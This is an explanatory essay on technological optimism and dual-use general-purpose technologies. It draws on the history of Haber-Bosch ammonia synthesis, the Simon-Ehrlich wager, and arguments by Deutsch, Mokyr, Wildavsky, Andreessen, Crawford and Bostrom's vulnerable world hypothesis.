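# Technological Optimism and the Risks of Dual-Use General-Purpose Technologies

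## What dual-use and general-purpose technologies are, and what counts as optimism

Technological optimism is the view that a technology's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, make having it better than going without it. Optimists point to a long record of better tools bringing more food, better medicine and longer lives. Critics answer that the same tools have harmful uses, and that a good record cannot rule out a single disaster from which nobody recovers. A third group focuses mostly on institutions, meaning the laws, firms, agencies and treaties that determine who may use a technology and for what. The dispute is sharpest over technologies with many uses, because developing them for one purpose also makes them available for the others.

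### General-purpose technologies

Economists call a technology general-purpose when it changes most of the economy. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the usual three-part test in 1995: the technology spreads to most sectors, keeps improving, and makes further inventions possible. In a restatement by the economists Jovanovic and Rousseau, the second part is that the technology keeps improving and so keeps lowering costs for its users. Electricity clearly meets the test. It runs factories, homes and hospitals, it became cheaper and more reliable over decades, and the radio and the computer could not exist without it.

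Other cases are debatable. Jovanovic and Rousseau compared information technology with electricity and concluded that the two eras were similar, while the economist Robert Gordon held that information technology did not measure up. Richard Lipsey and Kenneth Carlaw, who used a slightly different test, counted 24 general-purpose technologies in history, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. The gains can also come late, and productivity may even fall at first while firms build new infrastructure and workers learn new skills.

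### Dual use

Export law uses "dual use" in a narrow sense. The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 covers items, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual use export controls*. The definition also includes anything that could help to design, make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, as Digital Watch's *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force* notes. Such controls can apply to unexpected products, such as the PlayStation 2 games console, which fell under special trade rules in its early days because missile guidance also needs fast processing of detailed images.

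In the broad sense, a dual-use technology has both beneficial and harmful uses, whether or not they are military. The World Health Organization's 2010 guidance on the life sciences used the term this way, for research that scientists intend for good but others could easily misapply. Most of the argument about optimism concerns the broad sense, because terrorists and criminals can do harm with technologies that militaries don't want.

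General-purpose technologies tend to be dual-use, and the three-part test helps explain why. A technology that spreads to most sectors will reach the arms industry too. When it improves and gets cheaper, it does so for every user, including those with bad intentions. Some of the inventions it makes possible will be weapons. The underlying reason is that a general-purpose technology supplies a capability, such as cheap power or fast calculation, and users choose what to do with it.

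Technologies also move from military to civilian use. The economist Vernon Ruttan studied six general-purpose technologies that American military procurement helped to develop, including computers, aircraft and the internet. He thought commercial development would mostly have happened anyway, except for nuclear power.

Dual-use and general-purpose technologies are still distinct categories. The image intensifiers in night-vision goggles serve both soldiers and wildlife filmmakers, but they are not general-purpose. Dual-use technologies also differ in distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell a harmful use from a harmless one.

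### A worked example: ammonia

The Haber-Bosch process, the industrial synthesis of ammonia, has fed billions of people, armed a country at war and polluted water on every inhabited continent. It is a borderline general-purpose technology. Lipsey and Carlaw's list of such technologies leaves it out, but ammonia is used to make fertilizer, explosives, dyes and artificial fibres, and the effort to produce it established high-pressure chemistry as an industrial field.

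Crops need nitrogen, but most plants cannot use the nitrogen gas that makes up 78% of the air. Farmers long relied on manure, on legumes (which can fix nitrogen from the air) and later on mined deposits. Until 1914, sodium nitrate from Chile supplied two-thirds of the world's nitrogen fertilizer, according to *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* (Travis, 2015). In 1898 the British scientist William Crookes warned of a food crisis once the deposits ran out. Estimates of how long they would last ranged from two decades to more than a century.

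The German chemist Fritz Haber found a practical way to combine nitrogen with hydrogen:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The reaction gives off heat, so low temperatures favour ammonia but make the reaction far too slow. Heating speeds it up but also breaks down the ammonia. Haber used a catalyst and high pressure, which favours ammonia because four volumes of gas become two, and removed the ammonia quickly as it formed. Even so, he expected a yield of only about 8% at 600°C and 200 atmospheres, so his apparatus recirculated the unreacted gas. Carl Bosch, of the chemical company BASF, then scaled up the bench-top device, which was less than a metre high, to a factory. The BASF plant at Oppau began production on 9 September 1913 at 20 tons a day, and the ammonia went into fertilizer.

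*How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimates that nitrogen from the process fed 48% of humanity in 2008. The estimate assumes that, without the process, other improvements would have raised farm productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000. Assuming larger gains from plant breeding or irrigation would lower the number. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) puts most estimates at 40 to 50%, and gives reasons to doubt that anything else could have filled the gap: legumes yield less than cereals, while manure only recycles nitrogen already on the farm, and much of today's manure comes from animals raised on synthetically fertilized feed. Carnegie Science's *Green fertilizers could revolutionize agriculture and increase food security* gives a more recent figure of 3.8 billion people, or half the world. These figures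 are estimates, but all of them would have to be badly wrong for the benefit to be small.

Explosives need nitrogen too, in the form of nitric acid. At the start of the First World War, Germany made most of its acid from Chilean nitrate. In December 1914 the Royal Navy destroyed a German squadron off the Falkland Islands, and from then on its blockade kept the nitrate out. Germany had taken about 33% of Chile's nitrate exports in 1913 and took none from 1915 onwards, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*. The German state paid BASF six million marks to expand. The company's chemists developed catalysts for turning ammonia into nitric acid, and BASF began producing the acid in May 1915. By the end of the war, Oppau and a second works at Leuna were making 650 tons of ammonia a day, more than thirty times Oppau's starting rate. BASF's company history page *1914*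 describes the war as when Germans first became aware of the "two-sided nature" of many industrial products.

The effect of the Haber-Bosch process on the First World War is less clear than popular accounts suggest. 1914-1918-online repeats the view that, without synthetic nitrogen, Germany would have run short of munitions and lost the war by 1915. But Haber-Bosch was not the only synthetic source. Travis reports that in 1918 Hoechst made 375 tons of nitric acid a day against BASF's 140, and Hoechst relied heavily on calcium cyanamide, which was made by a rival method of capturing nitrogen. Erisman et al. link the Haber-Bosch process to 100–150 million deaths in twentieth-century armed conflicts, but they do not estimate how many of those people would have lived had Haber failed. The Allied armies of 1914–1918 could fill their shells with the help of Chilean nitrate.

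After 1918, the plants built to meet wartime demand could make fertilizer, but they could also go back to supplying explosives. The heise online article *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process* recounts how, at the Versailles peace talks, Bosch headed off a French proposal to close the Oppau and Leuna plants. He argued that the threat of famine knew no bounds, and in return he had to let the French use the ammonia patent. An explosion later destroyed the Oppau plant and killed 599 people.

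The environmental damage is different because it is unintended and comes from the beneficial use. Crops take up only about 35% of the synthetic nitrogen that farmers spread, according to *Self-fertilizing crops*, a 2025 paper on plant biotechnology. The remaining 75 million tons or so a year escape into water and air. In lakes and coastal waters, this nitrogen feeds algal blooms that use up oxygen and leave dead zones where fish cannot survive, according to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Biogeochemical flows*. Soil microbes turn some of the nitrogen into nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas 265 times as strong as carbon dioxide over a century.

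Making, transporting and using synthetic nitrogen fertilizer produced 2.1% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2018, according to Menegat, Ledo and Tirado (2022) in *Greenhouse gas emissions from global production and use of nitrogen synthetic fertilisers*. *Greenhouse gas emissions from nitrogen fertilisers could be reduced* gives a higher figure of about 5%, from a study that also maps manure. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2025* puts deliberate nitrogen fixation for agriculture at 165 million tonnes a year, against a safe limit of 62 million. The 165 million tonnes include nitrogen fixed by crops.

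Erisman et al. weighed the food against the ammunition and found it "questionable" how far the consequences were beneficial on balance. Many readers will disagree because feeding half of humanity is such a large benefit, but to do so they need some idea of what counts as a favourable balance.

### What optimism claims

Philosophers have given this question little systematic attention. In 2022 John Danaher proposed an account of techno-optimism, and Peter Königs published an objection to it. On Danaher's account, as Königs reports it, an optimist believes that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. This is a stronger claim than that technology makes the world better, since a better world could still contain more bad than good.

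Königs thinks Danaher's definition is too demanding. Someone who firmly believes that technology will make the world a much better place is surely an optimist, even if she has never considered whether the world contains more good than bad. The definition works even less well for single technologies. A person can be optimistic about gene editing without supposing that it will make the good in the world outweigh the bad, and restricting the definition to technology in general would be ad hoc. Danaher could reply that he wanted a useful definition, not one that matches ordinary speech. Königs answers that people ask about optimism to decide whether to speed technology up, regulate it or stop it, and for that they need to know only whether it is likely to make things better or worse.

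The simplest alternative, that an optimist believes technology makes things better, ignores risk. Königs therefore defines optimism by the whole range of possible outcomes, each with its probability and its value. An optimist about a technology believes that this distribution is favourable, meaning that we should prefer the technology's arrival to the status quo. A pessimist believes that it is unfavourable. He gives three scenarios:

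| Scenario | Possible outcomes | Warranted attitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Certain net benefit | Optimism |
| 2 | High probability of a significant benefit, small probability of a negligible harm | Optimism |
| 3 | About 80% probability of a net benefit, about 20% probability of human extinction | Pessimism |

In the third scenario the technology will probably make life better, but Königs still classes the person who believes this as a pessimist, so expecting a technology to be probably good is not enough for optimism. He writes that if somebody professed optimism about AI because it had only a 20% chance of destroying civilization, we would take it for a cynical joke.

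An expected-value calculation gives the same result. Let G be the value of the benefit and L the loss from extinction, both measured against the status quo. The expected change is 0.8G − 0.2L, which is positive only if G is more than a quarter of L. Few benefits are that large, since L includes everything humanity has and might still have. Königs does not commit to this method, and he admits that "favourable" remains somewhat vague.

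His definition is easier to satisfy than Danaher's, but it is still hard to apply. A technology's effects are hard to predict. Haber foresaw that farming would need millions of tons of fixed nitrogen, but he could not foresee the loss of biodiversity that followed. Outcomes are also hard to value, even when their probabilities are known. Königs asks how small the risk of extinction would have to be before we should welcome superintelligent AI, and leaves the question open. Using the status quo as a baseline also requires care, because it can change even without the new technology. In 1908, going without synthetic ammonia meant depending on Chilean deposits that might run out within a generation.

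The harms of ammonia were terrible, but there were always people left to clean up, rebuild and change the rules. In the third scenario, no such recovery would be possible. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless policing or global governance changes greatly. That devastation could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. At a constant rate of 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 90% chance of getting through a century without one.

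## The optimists' case from the history of tools

Ammonia is a single case, and optimists argue from the whole history of tools. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Tools have repeatedly relieved serious hardship.
2. Tools also did harm, but further tools and knowledge repaired most of it.
3. The process that did this is still at work.
4. So people should welcome powerful new tools.

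The argument is inductive, so all three premises could be true and the conclusion still false if some new tool differs from the old ones in a relevant way. Danaher thinks a techno-optimist has to defend claims about facts, values, evaluation and technology. History helps mainly with the claims about facts and technology. It cannot settle how to weigh a large gain against a small chance of ruin.

### Children, incomes and famines

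The best evidence for the first premise is the fall in child mortality. By the usual estimates, more than 40% of children born in 1800 died before the age of five, compared with about 4% now. The rate has fallen by 60% since 1990, according to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026). Deaths fell fastest from causes that have cheap remedies. Among children aged between one month and five years, mortality from diarrhoea dropped 75% between 2000 and 2024, and mortality from pneumonia dropped 63%. Vaccines, antibiotics, rehydration salts and cleaner water account for much of this decline. Deaths from premature birth, which is harder to treat cheaply, fell by only about a third.

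Other measures also improved. Global life expectancy was around 30 years in 1800. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) reports that it rose from 57 in 1968 to 73 in 2023, and that undernourishment in developing countries fell from 37% of people around 1970 to 8.2% in 2024. The economics site Econlib reports that poverty fell from around 90% of humanity to less than 10%. The early poverty figures are reconstructions, because nobody surveyed household incomes in 1820, and estimates from national output can miss the food that families grew for themselves. But the fall is too large for such errors to explain.

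Famine is a harder case for the optimist. Alex de Waal, who studies the history of famine, estimated that great famines killed over 900,000 people a year between 1870 and 1980, and about 75,000 a year in the decades after. Higher farm yields helped, but de Waal attributes much of the decline to politics, because war and government policy caused most of the worst modern famines. The deadliest on record, in China from 1959 to 1961, followed from Mao's farm policy.

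Progress has also slowed. UNICEF reports that child mortality fell by 3.9% a year between 2000 and 2015 but by only 1.5% a year since. In 2024, 4.9 million children under five died, and UNICEF's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) states that proven, low-cost measures could prevent most such deaths. The highest national death rate for young children is 57 times the lowest. This is good evidence that the tools work but weaker evidence for inventing more of them, since many of these children died because they lacked tools that already exist.

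The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, thinned the ozone layer. Chemists worked out why, firms developed substitutes, and the layer is now recovering. Catalytic converters and unleaded petrol removed much of the pollution from car exhaust. In both cases governments had to force the change by law, so knowledge alone was not enough. Other harms have not been repaired. Carbon dioxide is still building up in the atmosphere, and farming fixes far more nitrogen than the safe limit.

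### The long wait before 1800

Life apparently did not improve steadily from the first farms onwards, as it should have if better tools make life better. The economic historian Gregory Clark argued in 2007 that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person of 100,000 BC. Skeletons suggest that early farmers were often shorter and sicker than the foragers before them. *The past and the future of innovation* (Mokyr, 2018) describes about 97% of recorded history as a stationary state, in which growth was slow, intermittent and reversible. Yet those millennia produced the plough, the sail, the water mill and the printing press.

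The usual explanation is the Malthusian trap, named after the economist Thomas Malthus. A better plough gives each family more food, so more of its children survive, and the population grows until each person's share of the harvest is about as small as before. England escaped because output grew faster than population. Its farmers now grow about ten times as much food on the same land as they did four centuries ago, according to Our World in Data (2025). Later, birth rates fell as well.

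Most optimists accept all this. A world that feeds more people may count as an improvement in itself, even if none of them lives better. But accepting the trap changes the first premise, because tools did not reliably raise living standards until something else changed in the eighteenth century. The favourable record therefore covers roughly 250 years rather than 10,000. Who received the early gains of industrialization is a separate dispute. Optimists still need to explain what changed in the eighteenth century and why it should last.

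### People as the ultimate resource

The American economist Julian Simon argued in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that a growing population causes shortages, but that the shortages lead people to find ways to end them. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight* describes four responses: people use less of the material, look for new supplies, find substitutes and recycle. Most would-be inventors fail, at their own expense, but a few succeed.

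Few economists would dispute this much. Simon made the bolder claim, which The Daily Omnivore's *Simon–Ehrlich Wager* (2013) quotes, that prices eventually fall below their pre-shortage level, leaving people better off than if the problem had never arisen. A larger population creates more problems but also has more people to solve them. Synthetic ammonia fits the pattern well, since fear of a nitrate shortage led to a substitute far more plentiful than nitrate had ever been.

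Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021), which is sympathetic to Simon, argues that the mechanism depends on property rights, the rule of law and free exchange. The mechanism also requires the scarce thing to have a price.

### The Simon-Ehrlich wager

Simon's best-known opponent was Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. In 1980 Simon challenged him to a bet on the price of raw materials and let him choose the materials and the period. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years. Simon would pay the group the difference if the basket's inflation-adjusted price rose, and they would pay him if it fell.

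All five metals became cheaper, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. Accounts differ on how far the basket's price fell. Reason gives more than 50%, apparently by reading the cheque as 58% of the original $1,000, while HumanProgress gives 36%. The lower figure is more plausible because, according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), tin and tungsten fell by more than 60% and copper by around 20%, but nickel and chromium fell only slightly, and those five changes cannot average 58%. The cheque was probably larger than a 36% fall would suggest because the two sides settled in 1990 dollars, after a decade in which American consumer prices rose by more than half.

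Several researchers have since asked who would have won at other times:

| Study | Bets examined | How it measured prices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | 99 ten-year bets, 1900–2008 | Adjusted for inflation | Ehrlich wins 61.6% |
| Our World in Data | Each metal in each decade since 1900 | Adjusted for inflation | About even |
| HumanProgress | 110 ten-year bets, 1900–2019 | Hours of blue-collar work | Simon wins 54.2% |
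| HumanProgress | 73 ten-year bets, without US war years | Hours of blue-collar work | Simon wins 69.9% |

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, concluded that Simon was lucky in the decade of his bet, which was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich's side in their data. The later results in Simon's favor depend on dividing prices by hourly pay and on leaving out war years. When HumanProgress adjusts for pay, the basket costs 87% less in 2019 than in 1900, but the money price of the metals rose about thirtyfold while pay rose more than two-hundredfold. Workers can therefore afford far more metal, which matters, but this doesn't show that metal became less scarce. Leaving out war years is also debatable, because the original contract would have lapsed only if the United States was at war on the closing date. Excluding the War on Terror also removes part of the price boom of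 the 2000s, which Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, attributes to China's rapid industrialization.

Ten years is too short to test either man's view, because wars, recessions and cartels also move metal prices. The long run is more informative. Our World in Data notes that the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel a year as in 1900, at prices that have hardly changed. Kirchner cites David Jacks, who finds a modest upward trend in prices since 1950 across 42 commodities. This counts against Ehrlich, who expected steep rises, but it doesn't quite support Simon's bolder claim that prices end up lower than before.

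Ehrlich compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says how well things are going as he passes the tenth floor. He considered metals a minor point and worried about the planet's declining ability to absorb human damage. In 1995 he and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered a second bet, on 15 trends that included carbon dioxide levels, temperature and the number of species. Simon refused because he thought these trends too remote from human welfare. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak, in *Care to Wager Again*, found that Ehrlich and Schneider would have come out ahead over the first decade. But the direct measures of welfare that Simon preferred mostly improved.

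Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), written by a friend of Ehrlich's, reports that Ehrlich later admitted to underestimating markets. It argues that he was right about the larger point, because nobody buys or sells a stable climate. Unless a government taxes or caps emissions, no price rises as the climate deteriorates to reward the person who could fix it. This is a serious gap in Simon's account, since many of technology's worst side effects fall on things without a price.

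### Problems that knowledge can solve

The physicist David Deutsch offers a more general reason for optimism, which does not depend on markets. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that any physical change is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. If people could never make a change happen, however much they knew, that would be a regularity in nature, and hence a law. He concludes that people can solve any problem whose solution the laws of physics permit, given the right knowledge.

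Deutsch also holds that problems are inevitable, because each solution brings new ones. He doesn't think going back to nature would make people safe, because an English winter would kill an unprotected person, and only knowledge of clothing, fire and building makes England habitable. In his view, forecasts of disaster tend to go wrong because they include the problems people can foresee but not the knowledge nobody has created yet.

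"Soluble" means only that a solution exists, and people can still fail to find it in time. Deutsch accepts this, and says that past civilizations fell because they did not learn fast enough. He concludes that people should create knowledge faster. That helps only if the dangers do not speed up as well, which is a question for models of growth and risk.

### Mokyr's feedback loop

Deutsch's argument would have been just as true in 1300, so it cannot explain why progress took off when it did. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, explains the timing by how two kinds of knowledge interacted. Propositional knowledge includes science and other beliefs about nature, while prescriptive knowledge consists of techniques. Before the Industrial Revolution, people often knew that a technique worked without knowing why, which made it hard to improve. Sustained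 growth began once advances in each kind of knowledge regularly led to advances in the other.

In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) gave several examples of new instruments that opened up new science, or new science that made new techniques possible. In 1643 Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure. Otto von Guericke then built a vacuum pump, and this line of work led to Denis Papin's model steam engine of 1707. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister corrected the colour distortions and blurring of earlier microscopes, which let biologists see bacteria clearly and prepared the way for the germ theory of disease. In the twentieth century X-ray crystallography helped reveal the structure of DNA and led to more than 20 Nobel prizes.

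The loop matters to the third premise because adding machines, opening trade and improving institutions all bring smaller and smaller gains, which Mokyr calls the "curse of concavity". Technology may be different, but Robert Gordon, who doubted that information technology measured up to electricity, believes inventors have already picked the low-hanging fruit. In support of his view, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a pattern called Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Mokyr replies that science builds taller ladders and that the tree is still growing. He described AI as a "fabulous" research assistant and cited a Google DeepMind system that identified 2.2 million new crystal structures.

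Mokyr's confidence does not extend to politics. He ended the lecture by ruling out "unbridled optimism", and his worries included nationalism, populism and barriers to migration. He was also concerned about speed, because institutions have usually adapted to new technology, but slowly, and in nature sudden shocks can cause extinctions where gradual change would not. In the published text of July 2026, quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable* (2026), he likewise writes that people can generate the knowledge to cope with climate change and ageing populations, but that there is "no guarantee" institutions will respond in time. So the feedback loop could still be working, as the third premise requires, and the conclusion could fail because the loop works too fast for institutions to keep up.

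### Safety through trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, argued that new technology is a source of safety. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he criticized the demand for "trial without error", meaning that nobody should try anything until they can show it will do no harm. The same activity often brings both harm and benefit, so banning it to prevent the harm also loses the benefit. His example was jogging, which raises a person's risk of a heart attack during the run, although people who exercise regularly have a lower risk overall. A rule based only on the risk during the run would ban jogging and cause more heart attacks.

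Wildavsky thought that nobody can anticipate most dangers, so a society does better to build resilience, the ability to cope with trouble once it comes. Resilience takes wealth, spare capacity and general knowledge, which all come from trying new things. Small trials expose faults while they are still easy to correct. Anticipation makes sense only against dangers that people understand well and can prevent at a reasonable cost.

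This is probably the most useful of the four accounts for deciding what to do, because it includes a test. The philosopher Robert Goodin, writing about nuclear power, pointed out that trial and error works only if the errors are small and people can quickly notice and correct them. Early aircraft passed this test, because although each crash was terrible for those on board, investigators learned from it and later aircraft were safer. Chlorofluorocarbons came closer to failing, since factories made them for more than forty years before anyone suspected that they damaged the ozone layer.

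### Andreessen and the cost of delay

The technology venture capitalist Marc Andreessen turned these ideas into a political programme in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He thinks everything good follows from growth, which comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He argues that only technology can keep growth going forever, because populations are shrinking in rich countries and resource use has limits. He calls the combination of technology and free markets the "techno-capital machine", in which falling prices free up people and money for further invention. He wants to speed this machine up deliberately, with abundant energy and AI as its main inputs.

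In his manifesto, Andreessen borrows Simon's phrase "the ultimate resource" and imagines a population of 50 billion or more. He quotes Deutsch on the duty to be optimistic, but denies being a utopian and says he takes people as they are. To the charge that technology enriches only its makers, he answers with an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture about 2% of the value they create, while the rest goes to everyone else. But that estimate is based on productivity figures, which leave out most pollution.

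Andreessen claims that more technology can solve any material problem, natural or man-made. This is a stronger claim than any in Mokyr or Wildavsky, and his manifesto supports it by listing successes, such as vaccines and electric light, but no failures. He names "existential risk" and "risk management" among the ideas he opposes. He is harshest about the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should guard against serious harm before there is proof of it. He says its inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power, although historians usually trace it to West German policy on air pollution. James Pethokoukis, another optimist, makes a more careful argument in a book that The New Atlantis' *Accelerating to Where?* reviews. He thinks precautionary thinking was one of several causes of the slowdown in American progress after the early 1970s.

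The manifesto's most important argument is that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, so any slowing of AI "will cost lives". Andreessen calls such preventable deaths a form of murder. If a technology would save *N* lives a year, then holding it back for *D* years leads to *N* × *D* deaths. A treatment that prevented a tenth of current deaths among young children would save 490,000 lives a year, so even a few months' delay would mean many more deaths. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971 by replacing coal and other fossil fuels. Countries that chose coal over nuclear plants gave up some of that benefit, and the resulting deaths matter just as much even though the victims are hard to identify.

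Delay does harm, and regulators often neglect that harm because the victims of a missing technology do not know who they are. But the formula is complete only if delay changes nothing except the date a technology arrives, and it might also change what arrives. A drug trial delays good drugs but also keeps harmful ones off the market, which is why few people call drug testing murder. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues similarly in Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it brings. He and his co-authors want its development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year. If they are right about the danger, a delay could save more lives than it takes. Andreessen assumes that they are wrong and gives no reason in the manifesto.

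Andreessen does not seem to have softened his views since. On 1 January 2026 his firm reissued the podcast *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023) without revising the argument.

### Crawford's more moderate version

Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, shares much of this outlook but treats dealing with risk as part of the work of progress. *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a book he published online in instalments, argues that technology is good because it promotes human well-being, not in itself, so a technology that made people worse off would fail by his own standard. In *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, he accepts that progress has unavoidable costs and risks, from pollution to "rogue AI". He calls his attitude "solutionism", by which he means that people should admit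 such problems in full and then set about solving them. Crawford can therefore treat existential risk, which Andreessen lists among his enemies, as a problem to work on.

In his 2025 chapter *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, Crawford expects AI to let people do far more of what they want. He places it in a long history in which growth has improved the means of further growth. In December 2025 he announced that MIT Press would publish a revised version of the book.

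In March 2026, Crawford wrote in *The Roots of Progress* about six weeks of programming with AI agents. He said he had built several apps by telling the agents what he wanted, and he concluded that the technology was already changing the world. The first app went well until it filled with bugs. He then found that the agent had not been writing automated tests, a basic precaution in software, so he gave his agents written rules for testing and for keeping experiments away from real data. This was trial and error as Wildavsky recommended it, and it worked because a bug in a to-do list is small, obvious and easy to fix.

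## The critics' case that one bad invention could undo the gains

Some critics of optimism worry about an invention whose first serious failure would leave nobody able to fix it. They mostly accept the optimists' account of history. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the effect of invention on people so far "overwhelmingly positive" and thinks the future may be much better still. But he disagrees with the optimists about why no invention has yet destroyed the civilization that made it, giving no credit to care or wisdom and writing that "we have just been lucky".

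### Earlier warnings

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas made a moral case for this worry. He argued that when forecasts of a technology's distant effects conflict, people should give the worse forecast more weight. Evolution can tolerate mistakes because it proceeds in small steps, he wrote, whereas modern technology takes large steps quickly and leaves less chance to correct them. He accepted that people may gamble with what is theirs, but held that nobody has the right to risk humanity's existence.

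*Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes Jonas as writing that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming." He thought it unjust to mock alarmists when things turn out well. This is a fair defence of the chemists who warned about the ozone layer, because governments acted on their warning, but not of Paul Ehrlich, who said that hundreds of millions would starve whatever anyone did.

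Jonas's rule also does not always favour caution about technology. In 1898, William Crookes predicted a food crisis that would come from lacking an invention. Anyone who gave his forecast extra weight would have hurried to develop synthetic ammonia.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in a 2000 essay in *Wired* that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, unlike nuclear weapons, need no rare materials or large facilities, so knowledge alone might be enough for a small group to cause mass destruction. He proposed giving up some lines of research.

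In 2003 the British astronomer Martin Rees gave civilization no better than even odds of surviving the century. He also predicted that by 2020 a single act of bioterrorism or a laboratory error would cause a million casualties, and the psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him. COVID-19 killed far more than a million people, but scientists have disputed whether it came from a laboratory. In *The Precipice* (2020) the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six and attributed almost all of it to human activity. Both estimates are personal judgements, since neither man could calculate the odds from a record of past cases.

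### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls are mixed blessings or moderately harmful ones. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. People have drawn a great many balls, none of them black, but Bostrom points out that they cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

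Bostrom illustrates this risk with a thought experiment. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, annoyed that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine", went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Nuclear bombs later turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one.

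Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. Even if he had convinced President Roosevelt and the government had closed every university physics department, the excluded students would have wondered what the secret was, and some would have guessed it. Scientists abroad would have found it independently. Governments might then have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, but broken glass is everywhere. Extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

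In Bostrom's optimistic ending, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance, and the police may shoot anyone who owns forbidden materials. In the pessimistic ending, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more, but the danger returns once the survivors relearn how to make glass and electric current.

This history differs from the real one in a fact of physics that nobody chose and nobody knew in 1933. Energy was never the obstacle to an easy bomb. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity. The thought experiment shows that an easy bomb would be a disaster and that people might not see it coming, but it doesn't show that the laws of nature allow anything similar.

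### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is roughly that the urn contains at least one black ball. His exact version is conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make it extremely likely that civilization will be devastated, unless the world has by then moved far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

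1. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of people strongly disapprove of the act.
2. The world has no reliable way to make countries cooperate on global problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and governments have the usual wide range of human motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

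Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is now about 1.2 billion people, and it is more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. World GDP fell by perhaps 15% in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

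Civilization could probably recover from a disaster that barely met this threshold. Bostrom set it below extinction because he wanted to know what would be bad enough to justify drastic remedies. He thought that even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. The lower threshold also makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy.

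A vulnerability can also end. Bombs that are easy to make would stop being a danger if people found an affordable defense against them, but the world would stay vulnerable permanently if no such defense is possible.

### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom's types differ in who causes the devastation and why:

| Type | Who causes the devastation | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few people who want destruction and have easy means | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
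| 2a | Powerful actors with strong incentives to use destructive force | A nuclear standoff in which whoever strikes first is safe |
| 2b | Very many people, each doing slight harm for an ordinary benefit | Global warming several times worse than the real kind |
| 0 | Nobody intends it, because the technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into "strange matter" |

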